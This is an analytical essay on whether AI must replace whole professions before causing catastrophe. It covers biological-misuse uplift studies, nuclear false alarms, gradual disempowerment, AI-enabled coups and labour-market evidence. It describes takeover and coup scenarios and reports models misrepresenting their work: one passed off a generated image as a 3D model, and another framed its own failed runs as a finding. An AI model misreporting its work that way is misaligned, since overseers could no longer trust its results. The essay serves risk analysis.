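A human attacker already has a motive, a body and money, which an AI attempting a takeover would have to acquire or do without. AI that supplies only what the attacker lacks can contribute to a catastrophe without being able to do any job. Misuse is therefore the simplest counterexample to the claim that AI must first be able to replace whole professions. It doesn't require an AI with goals of its own, and the argument about power stations doesn't apply, because the AI could finish its part before anybody dies.

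AI adds to the risk in such a case if the attacker would have failed without it. A sceptic might object that the killer is the person and not the AI. That distinction may settle who is to blame, but it doesn't change the added risk.

### Two steps out of ten

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with AI's help than without it. It can be large even when AI is far from able to replace anyone.

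Suppose a project has ten steps, all of which must succeed. A group has a 90% chance of success at each of eight steps and a 5% chance at each of the other two, so its chance of completing the project is about 0.1%. If an AI system raises the chance of success at each of the two hard steps to 50%, the group's overall chance rises to about 11%, a hundredfold increase. The system helps with only a fifth of the steps, and each of those still fails half the time, so no employer would use it to replace a worker who does the whole job.

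A second system might do the eight familiar steps perfectly but give no help with the other two. It would do 80% of the work and seem much closer to replacing the group, but it would raise the chance of success only from 0.1% to 0.25%. Anyone who judged danger by how much of a job AI can do would wrongly rank this system as more dangerous than the first.

The example assumes that AI can help with the steps the group can't do. The sceptic can reply that in biology those steps take practical skill, which people learn in a laboratory and can't get from a chatbot.

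### A trial with 153 novices

Written tests suggested that AI would be a great help. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports results from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Leading experts scored 22% on average, novices with AI scored 28%, and recent models alone scored 55% to 61%. The novices evidently left much of the models' knowledge unused.

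*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. For eight weeks in mid-2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that modelled the production of a virus. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

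Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They later calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

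They also pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. This analysis is weaker evidence because they devised it after the main result. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect or even lowered the success rate, but a very large benefit is unlikely. People with AI did tend to get further before they failed. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, the completion rate was higher with AI than without it.

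In the ten-step project, multiplying the success rate on the two hard steps by 1.4 would raise the overall chance from about 0.1% to about 0.2%. On this evidence, the help that mid-2025 models gave novices was not very worrying. The participants also had an easier task than an attacker would, since they didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or join the tasks into one project. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks and might not be a novice. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

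*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, makes the result less reassuring. They examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks and found that only 29 people had used a plan that could have worked, not 56 as the original figures suggested. Since 12 people completed the task, the success rate at the practical stage could be as high as 41%, rather than 21%, which weakens the evidence that practical skill was the main obstacle. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

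The 41% may be inflated, because people who noticed that the advice was wrong may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, it weakens the argument that a lack of practical skill will stop novices however good the models become. Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They base this on long experience in laboratories, not on a trial.

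Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, or one with trained biologists. One reason is that these trials are slow. The 2025 trial took a team of four more than a year of dedicated work, according to someone who helped set it up (METR, 2026). By the time such a team reports its results, AI companies have usually replaced the models it tested.

### What developers say about newer models

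Most of the evidence about newer models comes from the companies that make them. Hindustan Times reports that in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. Being unable to rule this out is weaker than finding that the models would help.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for helping people and one for replacing experts. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of such a background. A model reaches CB-2 by "functionally replacing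 rare expert talent", which Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing novel weapons.

In September 2026, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It had been less sure about the earlier Mythos 5. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use that model to make weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having only CB-1 capabilities, because its weaknesses limit how far it can substitute for scarce experts.

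If Anthropic is right, AI can already help amateurs with known weapons even though it can't replace the specialists who would develop new ones. But this is Anthropic's judgement of its own product, and nobody has shown in a laboratory that an amateur would succeed.

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 also found a large gap between helping experts and replacing them. Teams wrote reports with the model's help, and graders scored them. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the results, quotes Anthropic as saying that no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also tended to overestimate how novel its ideas were. Yet the graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. In two exercises, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without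 the model.

The commentary agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but criticises Anthropic for not making clear what result would have led it to a different conclusion. The criticism is fair, because a threshold defined by whether AI can replace an expert is hard to test. In an outside review of the decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR points out how much the evidence depends on labour-intensive human exercises.

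In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested AI agents on one part of an expert's job. They gave the agents the records behind 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two agents met only about 41% of the grading criteria, which the researchers based on what the laboratory had decided. But the agents' responses to one-sentence hints showed that they often had the relevant knowledge. Such an agent would be a poor replacement for a scientist, but it could be very useful to a scientist who knew which hint to give.

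Skilled users are therefore more worrying than the trial's undergraduates. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". This is a much weaker claim than saying they were building a weapon.

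The wording of CB-2 has also moved towards AI replacing experts. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the threshold previously described help for moderately resourced teams backed by experts, but now requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The older wording is closer to the ten-step example, since a team with most of the necessary experts may need AI only for the skills it lacks.

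Safeguards can also keep attackers from using some of a model's capabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the widely available version, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks, and organisations have to apply for access to the less restricted version. These safeguards lower the risk, but only if attackers can't get around them or find an equally capable model without them.

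### Bad advice in a nuclear crisis

AI could also contribute to a catastrophe that nobody intended. Suppose a president has a few minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and an AI system that analyses sensor data wrongly reports an attack. The president believes the report and orders a launch. This could happen even if AI couldn't do the whole job of a general or an adviser, because the system only has to get one task wrong.

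This case doesn't fit the sceptic's argument that only very capable AI could be dangerous, because the system is dangerous due to being bad at its task. A better one might have prevented the war. Even Richards and colleagues accept that flawed AI in nuclear forces is dangerous.

The case depends on governments giving AI a role in the decision, which they could refuse to do, and on AI making war more likely than it would be with older warning systems and tired officers. AI might produce false alarms or leave leaders less time to think, but good AI might also catch errors that people would miss. The mechanism is credible, but how much risk AI adds, and whether it adds any overall, are open questions.

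### Whether anyone would survive

Either case refutes the necessity claim only if the catastrophe is existential. To be existential, an attack would have to kill nearly everyone or cause a collapse from which the survivors never recovered. Grey and Segerie list both nuclear war and engineered pandemics as catastrophic rather than existential. Their historical examples are the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 flu, which killed 50 to 100 million people.

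RAND's study gives the first possibility some support for pathogens but none for nuclear weapons. Its assessment of pathogens is expert judgement about something nobody has done. AI's ability to design new viruses is also easy to overstate. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026) disputes a widely reported claim that AI had generated novel viruses that infect bacteria. The blogger compares the AI model used in that work to one trained on many copies of a famous poem that then produces a slightly altered version.

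A weapon that could kill nearly everyone would presumably have to be novel, so on Anthropic's account AI would have to replace rare experts before it could help most groups build one. This is the best reply a sceptic has to the argument from misuse, but it supports only a weak form of the claim that AI must first be able to replace whole professions, because AI could replace a few specialists in weapons development without being able to replace accountants, nurses and judges. The reply also doesn't cover a group that already has the specialists and needs AI only to work faster or fill a gap.

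Such a group would also have to want everyone dead, presumably including its own members, and very few people do. Suppose one person in ten million would kill everyone if they could, and 10,000 people have the necessary skill. If the wish and the skill are unrelated, there is about a 0.1% chance that anyone has both. If AI raises the number of people with the skill to a million, the chance rises to about 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show why helping amateurs could matter even if they never became as good as the experts.

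The evidence for a collapse without recovery is weaker still. Grey and Segerie mention an argument that such a collapse is possible but extremely improbable. Nobody has seen a global collapse, so estimates of the chance of recovery rest mostly on reasoning. If AI-assisted misuse had a 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and one catastrophe in a thousand were permanent, the existential risk from this route would be 0.005%. A sceptic could reasonably call that negligible, though the one-in-a-thousand figure is also reasonable to dispute.

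The argument from misuse is therefore a much stronger reason to think that AI could cause a global catastrophe before it can replace whole professions than to think that it could end humanity's future that early. A small group might also do permanent damage without killing many people, by using AI to seize power and keep it. But that group might well need AI to replace workers, starting with the soldiers and officials who could otherwise refuse its orders.

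## The argument that replacing workers is itself the danger

Governments and companies treat people well partly because they need their labour, taxes and obedience, which people can withhold. Workers can strike, taxpayers can hide their income or move abroad, and soldiers sometimes refuse to follow a general who plans a coup. If governments and companies could get the same things from AI, people might lose whatever influence they have over these institutions.

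On this view, replacing workers causes the catastrophe, whereas in the arguments about takeover, AI's ability to do jobs is at most a sign of what else it can do. This argument therefore counts against the sceptic only if replacing some workers, rather than whole professions, is enough to cause the catastrophe.

### From unemployment to extinction

An early version of this argument appears in a survey of research directions by the AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020), *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. *ARCHES* lists "economic displacement of humans" as risk type 2b, covering scenarios in which AI systems have displaced people so thoroughly that most have no economic power to bid for the survival of the species.

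Critch and Krueger don't think unemployment alone could endanger humanity. Even an economy in which machines do most of the trading and consuming would be bleak but "not yet a global threat to human survival". The threat comes from autonomous corporations that outcompete every human institution. Idealists might set up the first ones to make finance or supply chains more efficient. Other autonomous corporations might later move into mining, oil drilling and forestry and sell raw materials to the rest. Once a group of these corporations could sustain and expand an economy without humans, people would have nothing left to trade for influence over it.

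The machine economy would then be dangerous by default because it would use up resources and produce waste. People might still survive if the leading corporations agreed to support them and protect their environment, but the corporations would need a reason to do so other than what people produced. The danger doesn't depend on anyone intending to kill people. Critch and Krueger expect safety measures to be lacking because no person or company is responsible for the machine economy as a whole.

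This route requires about as much replacement as Cotra's self-sufficient AI. But Critch and Krueger don't accept that AI must always be able to replace whole professions before it can threaten human survival. They think AI could lead to extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence.

### Economy, culture and state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how people might lose control without a takeover. It argues that large social systems serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human labour and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far.

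In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. A shopper can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and the shopper's money usually comes from a job. If AI does the work, wages stop being the main way that money reaches people. People then have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

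Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the replacement of workers with AI. A company that has people check every decision will lose business to one that lets AI decide. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for AI. Expectations can speed up the replacement, since a student who thinks AI will soon do accountancy has little reason to train as an accountant.

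The result could be relative or absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which people lose viable jobs until they can't afford to survive.

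The argument about culture starts from the fact that ideas have always needed people to sustain them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with the communities that held it, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could sustain a harmful ideology without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example, Sydney, which was a moody and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and other companies' models can now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

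The cultural part of the argument depends less on jobs than the other two. People could lose influence over their culture by choosing AI companions and AI-written news even if they all kept their jobs. This part also has the least evidence, since human users did much of the spreading of Sydney.

States have depended on people for taxes, for soldiers and police, and for officials who apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues follow historians who think this dependence encouraged governments to educate their citizens and give them political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, they say, investment in education helped bring about democracy two generations later. A state funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to invest in education. It might also use AI to predict protests and stop them before they put pressure on the government.

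The closest existing comparison is with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of their citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the comparison to argue that governments should tax AI before they lose their incentive to look after people. Its claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend oil money on jobs and benefits for citizens who have little say in politics. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The comparison is therefore better evidence that people would lose political influence than that they would lose welfare, and even the loss of influence seems to depend on the institutions a country already had.

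Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between companies, the state and public opinion can spread harm as well as contain it. People normally expect the state to restrain companies and public opinion to restrain the state. But the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both laws and attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people could do the same. This could happen even if no AI system had hidden goals.

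### Soldiers and officials

A coup would require AI to replace far fewer workers. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group seize power without the cooperation of many other people. AI systems loyal to one leader could do the work of soldiers and officials who might otherwise disobey.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need human agents in their security forces. This protects the public because a government can't do too much harm to the families its soldiers come from, and because individual soldiers can refuse an order to shoot. Both protections weaken as AI takes over military work, even if no one is planning a coup. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could leave any room for such disobedience. It suggests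 that countries might do best to insist that their adversaries keep humans in control. A country could want this even if it distrusts the other side's officers, as long as it thinks a machine would be worse.

A coup leader would have no reason to replace plumbers, accountants or teachers, and would presumably want the economy to keep running. Those workers could still resist. In 1920 a general strike helped defeat the Kapp Putsch in Germany within days, although the plotters had troops in Berlin. But troops who never refused an order and could watch every organiser would make such a strike much harder to hold.

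This route is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that AI must replace all professions first, provided the regime is permanent. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that AI must replace at least one profession, because AI would have to do much of what soldiers and officials do.

### Why the last human tasks matter

Replacing most of the work people do doesn't necessarily weaken workers. If the remaining tasks are essential and only people can do them, workers could become more valuable.

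Economists often model this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, which describes how far one input can stand in for another. Suppose output depends on an amount of AI, A, and an amount of labour, L, with equal weights. If the two are complements and the exponent is −1, output is

Y = (½A⁻¹ + ½L⁻¹)⁻¹

If each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, labour's share is A/(A + L). If AI and labour are perfect substitutes, output is ½A + ½L, and labour's share is L/(A + L). The table keeps labour at 1 and raises AI from 1 to 100.

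| | Output | Labour's share | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either case, AI = 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Complements, AI = 100 | 1.98 | 99% | 1.96 |
| Perfect substitutes, AI = 100 | 50.5 | 1% | 0.5 |

A hundredfold increase in AI nearly quadruples wages if AI and labour are complements, because labour then limits production. If they are substitutes, wages stay the same, but workers' share of the economy falls almost to zero.

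*Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) describes a switch from partial to full automation. As machines take over some steps of a complex task, demand for human work in the remaining steps rises. Once machines can do every step, they become substitutes for people, and demand for human work falls. Labour's share of income can therefore rise for years before it falls, and wages during the first phase would give no sign of the coming decline.

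The example also shows why the last human tasks are unlikely to be left to people. While only people can do them, output can never exceed 2, however much AI there is. Automating them raises output from about 2 to about 50, so the tasks that protect workers are also the most profitable to automate.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, extend this reasoning to people who make decisions. In their model, human thinking and software are complements under partial automation, so growth still depends on making scarce human work more productive. Under full automation, software can substitute for human thinking. It can then run on as many computers as people build, and growth can approach the rate at which computing power accumulates, historically 20 to 30% a year. But production also requires work by managers, politicians and generals, who become the bottleneck if they keep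 doing it. Growiec and Prettner conclude that explosive growth would require AI to take over high-level decisions, and they expect competition to push people into handing those decisions to AI.

Their formula for the probability of AI doom comes close to assuming the necessity claim:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that AI able to outperform people at every economically valuable task arrives, p₂ that it then takes over, p₃ that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ that, if they aren't, it fails to correct them when they later need to change. If each is 0.5, the risk is about 19%. Since p₁ multiplies both terms, the risk is zero if such AI never arrives. Growiec and Prettner don't argue for this at length, however, and they acknowledge that their focus on takeover leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse.

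Other models differ on how long the last human tasks would protect workers. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), labour stops being scarce before AI can do everything. Suppose that machines can do 99 times as much work as all people combined and that every task needs the same amount of work. Human work stays scarcer than machine work as long as only people can do more than 1% of tasks. Below that, there are more workers than those tasks need, and the surplus workers have to compete with machines for other work. The threshold in this model depends only on the amounts of labour and capital, even if tasks are strongly complementary.

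*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) also finds that capital's share of income approaches 100% in the long run even when tasks are complements, because machines keep taking over new ones. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), by contrast, labour's share dips and then settles at about 40%, or about 60% if people find enough new tasks. These results depend on assumptions about how far automation goes and how many new tasks appear, and the two sides disagree about both.

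### Comparative advantage and the cost of living

Economists usually answer fears of mass unemployment by citing comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at everything, it can't do everything at once, so people can still usefully do the work in which AI's advantage is smallest.

Suppose an AI system earns $1,000 an hour designing medicines. It could also clean an office in six minutes, a job that takes a person an hour. Using it to clean would cost its owner $100 in lost design work, so the owner should be willing to pay a person up to $100 to clean the office instead.

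Suppose companies copy the system until another hour of its time is worth only $10, roughly what its chips and electricity cost. Six minutes of its time are then worth $1, and nobody will pay the cleaner more than that. The job still exists, but the wage is below subsistence if the cleaner needs $3 for every hour worked to buy food and shelter. Comparative advantage guarantees that a person can do something useful, but not that the work will pay enough to live on.

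Much of this exchange was about *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a reply to the writer David Oks, who had argued that ordinary people needn't worry. The reply points out that everyone could remain employed while wages fell and the owners of AI took nearly all the gains. A commenter adds that prices would probably fall too, so the effect on workers depends on whether wages or the cost of living falls faster. If AI cut the price of food and shelter to 50 cents for each hour worked, a cleaner earning $1 an hour would be fine.

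Food and housing need land and energy, which AI would also use. Economists Korinek and Stiglitz, whose work Kulveit and colleagues summarise, consider the possibility that competition with rapidly multiplying AI would make basic necessities unaffordable.

A fall in labour's share also doesn't imply a fall in wages. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI reduces labour's share if the elasticity of substitution is above 1, but it reduces wages only if the elasticity is above about 3. Wages can fall in this model because the stock of physical capital is fixed, so AI and people have to share it. If physical capital were also fixed in the earlier example of perfect substitutes, with an exponent of one third, the hundredfold increase in AI would cut wages by nearly three-quarters while output rose about fourteenfold.

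Even then, people needn't become poorer. In this last example, a 5% tax on output would raise about twice as much as all workers earned before. Falling wages leave people worse off only if they have no other income and nobody gives them any. Whether they would be given any depends on ownership and politics.

### Shares, benefits and votes

People who own part of the AI economy would grow richer with it, which gives them a good reason not to fear poverty but a weaker reason not to fear losing influence. If the economy grows by 25% a year and a family's investments grow by 10%, after 20 years the family is almost seven times as rich, but its share of the economy has fallen to about 8% of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues cite a historical argument by Millidge that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs in this way during the Industrial Revolution, despite starting out far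 ahead. The aristocrats still had enough to live on. Owners also depend on courts and police to enforce their claims, and can't take that protection for granted if AI runs both.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that redistribution could keep people comfortable even if they own nothing, but they argue that it moves the problem from the economy to the state. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes needs them to be productive and cooperative, while one that hands out money from AI companies does not, and it can threaten to stop the payments. This is a reason to worry about what might happen later, but hardly a reason to reject redistribution.

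*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that considers letting AI systems act through a kind of corporation, points out that people could still elect representatives and regulate AI. Voting rights don't depend on having a job. Pensioners, for example, mostly don't work, but governments still compete for their votes.

But pensioners live in countries where other people work, and where human officials count the votes and carry out the result. Their example shows that a group can keep its influence without working, but not that everyone could. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that elections might continue while AI advised politicians and drafted and implemented laws, until the vote decided very little. Whether people would keep their influence without working depends largely on whether they have rights mainly because they have bargaining power or because laws and habits protect those rights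 once they exist. History offers support for both explanations, and no society has yet tested them separately.

### Whether people would let it happen

People would probably notice at least some of this and fight back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for including only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička thinks they describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, when history suggests that people would organise, argue and change course. People would also respond to what they expected AI to do, just as depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money.

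The objection is partly right. Local campaigns had already stopped some American data centre projects by early 2026, when AI had replaced relatively few workers. But resistance has to last even while competitors gain from adopting AI. Kulveit and colleagues think that a country which limited AI to protect its citizens might fall behind countries that didn't, so they regard such limits as temporary measures unless there is international agreement. Resistance could also do harm, since Jedlička thinks that conflict over AI's expected arrival could itself be among the most serious disruptions.

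His criticism is therefore a better reason to doubt forecasts of gradual disempowerment than to think it impossible. It applies especially to precise forecasts, such as a 2024 estimate by Critch that Kulveit and colleagues quote. Critch gave a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AGI in a way that led to extinction, and expected the last humans to die between 2040 and 2050 in most of those cases.

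### How much replacement it takes

People could begin to lose influence before anyone loses a job. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. If those teams outperform unaided people but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even while humans still hold every job. People could still reverse this drift, because the workers could ignore their AI assistants or stop using them.

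*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic means of getting it back. People who do essential work that machines can't do have such a means, because they can refuse to work. For the loss to be permanent, then, AI would probably have to replace the people whose refusal could bring a government or an economy to a halt, or a regime would have to be able to force them to work. These people include soldiers, police, senior officials and workers in power, transport and food supply, but not hairdressers, novelists or most lawyers.

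How many occupations AI would have to replace depends on the route. A coup might require replacing only security forces and part of the civil service, while Critch and Krueger's machine economy requires replacing nearly every occupation involved in production. The broader process that Kulveit and colleagues describe lies somewhere in between. In each case, AI must actually be doing the work, because soldiers can still refuse orders if AI could do their jobs but hasn't replaced them. This argument comes closest to supporting the sceptic's threshold, but even it doesn't require AI to replace every profession.

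Whether the outcome counts as existential depends partly on the definition. Critch and Krueger use the word only for extinction, so for them only the version in which people are poisoned or starved would count. Under the broader definition used here, a permanent loss of control can count even if everyone is well fed. Handing over decisions does not always count, because people often delegate while keeping the power to change the rules or take the decision back.

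The hardest case is one in which people lose relative power while their living standards rise. Kulveit and colleagues see an enormous loss of human potential if people can no longer direct the economy's resources towards their own ends. Someone who cares mainly about health, comfort and family life might reasonably think such a world better than the present one. That person and Kulveit and colleagues could agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe.

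## Which has come first so far, replaced workers or dangerous abilities

By late 2026 there was enough evidence about jobs and dangerous abilities to compare the two. Researchers had tested AI on paid work, and economists had looked for its effects in payroll data. Companies and governments had tested how well AI can hack, persuade and do AI research. In July, hundreds of AI agents attacked a real company.

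### Freelance projects and office tasks

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of whether AI can complete whole freelance projects. It uses 240 projects that freelancers on Upwork had already finished, such as 3D product designs, animated adverts and floor plans. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and three human reviewers compare its work with the freelancer's. The project counts as automated if most of them think a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good.

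When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent automated six projects, or 2.5% of the total. By July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 had reached 38 projects, or 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of that rise may come from more generous test conditions rather than better models. The first agents could spend $30 on each project. Fable 5 could usually spend $150 and work for up to 24 hours, while a second agent checked its work and sent it back for corrections.

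AI's success rate on the index doesn't fall as projects take people longer, whereas a trainee would do best on short jobs. Current models can finish in minutes some art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it. They can also make bad work look good. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was malformed.

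Human reviewers caught the problem by opening the 3D file, which AI judges often fail to do. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it until its overall pass rate for older models' work matched that of human reviewers. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers passed 6.25%. Reports that rely on AI graders may therefore greatly overstate AI's progress at work.

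Even a perfect score on the index wouldn't show that AI can replace freelancers. The projects exclude physical work, work that requires dealing directly with a client, and work whose results take a long time to judge, such as raising a website's position in search results. Graphic designers, for example, have to talk to their clients to keep them.

AI does much better on *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of office work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The test covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own field, and experts compare the AI's output with a professional's. The best models matched or beat the professionals almost half the time in the original results, and the best model did so about 74% of the time in updated results.

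The gap between 74% and 15.8% is partly due to differences in the tasks. A GDPval task usually ends in a single document or spreadsheet, whereas a freelance project may require several kinds of professional software and a set of consistent files. But even the freelance projects are simpler than a job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both tests and concluded that progress on them should go along with real usefulness. They don't think high scores would mean that AI could automate a digital profession from end to end, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained.

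Newer results are mixed. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal test with longer assignments (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). OpenAI also says the new model answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet analysis test correctly on all five attempts. This measure of reliability is more useful to an employer than an average score.

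The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of GDPval, on which GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores use Elo, the chess rating system. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of that size means graders would prefer the newer model's work in about 44% of comparisons. GPT-6 Astra took only 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for the older model, so its lower score may reflect less work per task rather than less ability.

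Epoch AI's researchers have come closest to testing AI as an employee, by giving it their own organisation's work. The tasks included designing graphics and planning research projects, and the researchers marked the results by the standards they apply to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work they produced.

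Some of the mistakes showed poor judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' answers that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a chart too cluttered to read.

Epoch now uses AI to partly automate one task, making basic charts. The researchers removed this task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. In a later round that included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none of the six models met the standard for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

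These results fit one experienced user's impression. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls the model "almost" AGI, defining AGI as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. The post notes that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many.

### Young workers and everyone else

Payroll data show no sign that AI has replaced workers on a large scale. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees of American firms that use ADP for payroll. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% in the fifth of occupations whose tasks language models could most easily automate.

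Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% from its 2022 level in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, while it grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest. In July 2025, this shortfall was 15%.

About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in other occupations, so the figure doesn't mean that one in five young workers lost a job to AI. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing the ones they had. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the declines occurred mainly where people use AI to do tasks for them, not where they use it as an aid.

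Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI handles written knowledge, which new graduates mostly rely on, better than knowledge gained from experience. If they are right, AI may be taking over the simpler parts of a profession and leaving the rest to senior staff. This partial replacement could continue for years while the profession survived. It could also leave the profession short of experienced people later, because firms would have trained fewer beginners.

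Other economists doubt that AI is responsible. The Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, and he thinks remote work is the more likely cause. An analysis by the New York Fed also found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs people can do remotely, and that AI didn't explain the rise in young workers' unemployment.

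Timing is a serious problem for the claim that AI caused the rise in graduate unemployment. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* traces the decline in graduates' advantage over other workers back to the 2010s, before employers could buy the AI products in question. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees. Those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, so something else has probably weakened the job market for both groups.

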